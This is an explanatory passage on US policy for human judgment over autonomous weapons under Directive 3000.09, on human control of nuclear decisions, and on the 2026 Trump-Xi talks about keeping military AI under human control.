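The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems from that review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets.

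The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop or request further instructions. This requirement is a kind of circuit breaker, but it sets no minimum time for a human decision. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre notes that US officers often speak of keeping humans "in the loop" even though this isn't official policy.

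The rule for nuclear weapons is firmer. US policy requires human control over decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. Scharre would like all nuclear powers to join, but sees no easy way to verify such a promise. A human's role in a decision is harder to check than the number of missile silos because it depends on software and procedures that no state will show to its rivals.

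Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to a December 2026 column by Catherine Thorbecke, China's account of the meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

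Even if both governments confirmed Bessent's version, they would have to define "involved", because a Patriot operator with one minute and an intelligence officer with 20 seconds were both involved. A strict reading might also forbid the automatic ship defences that both countries would want to keep.
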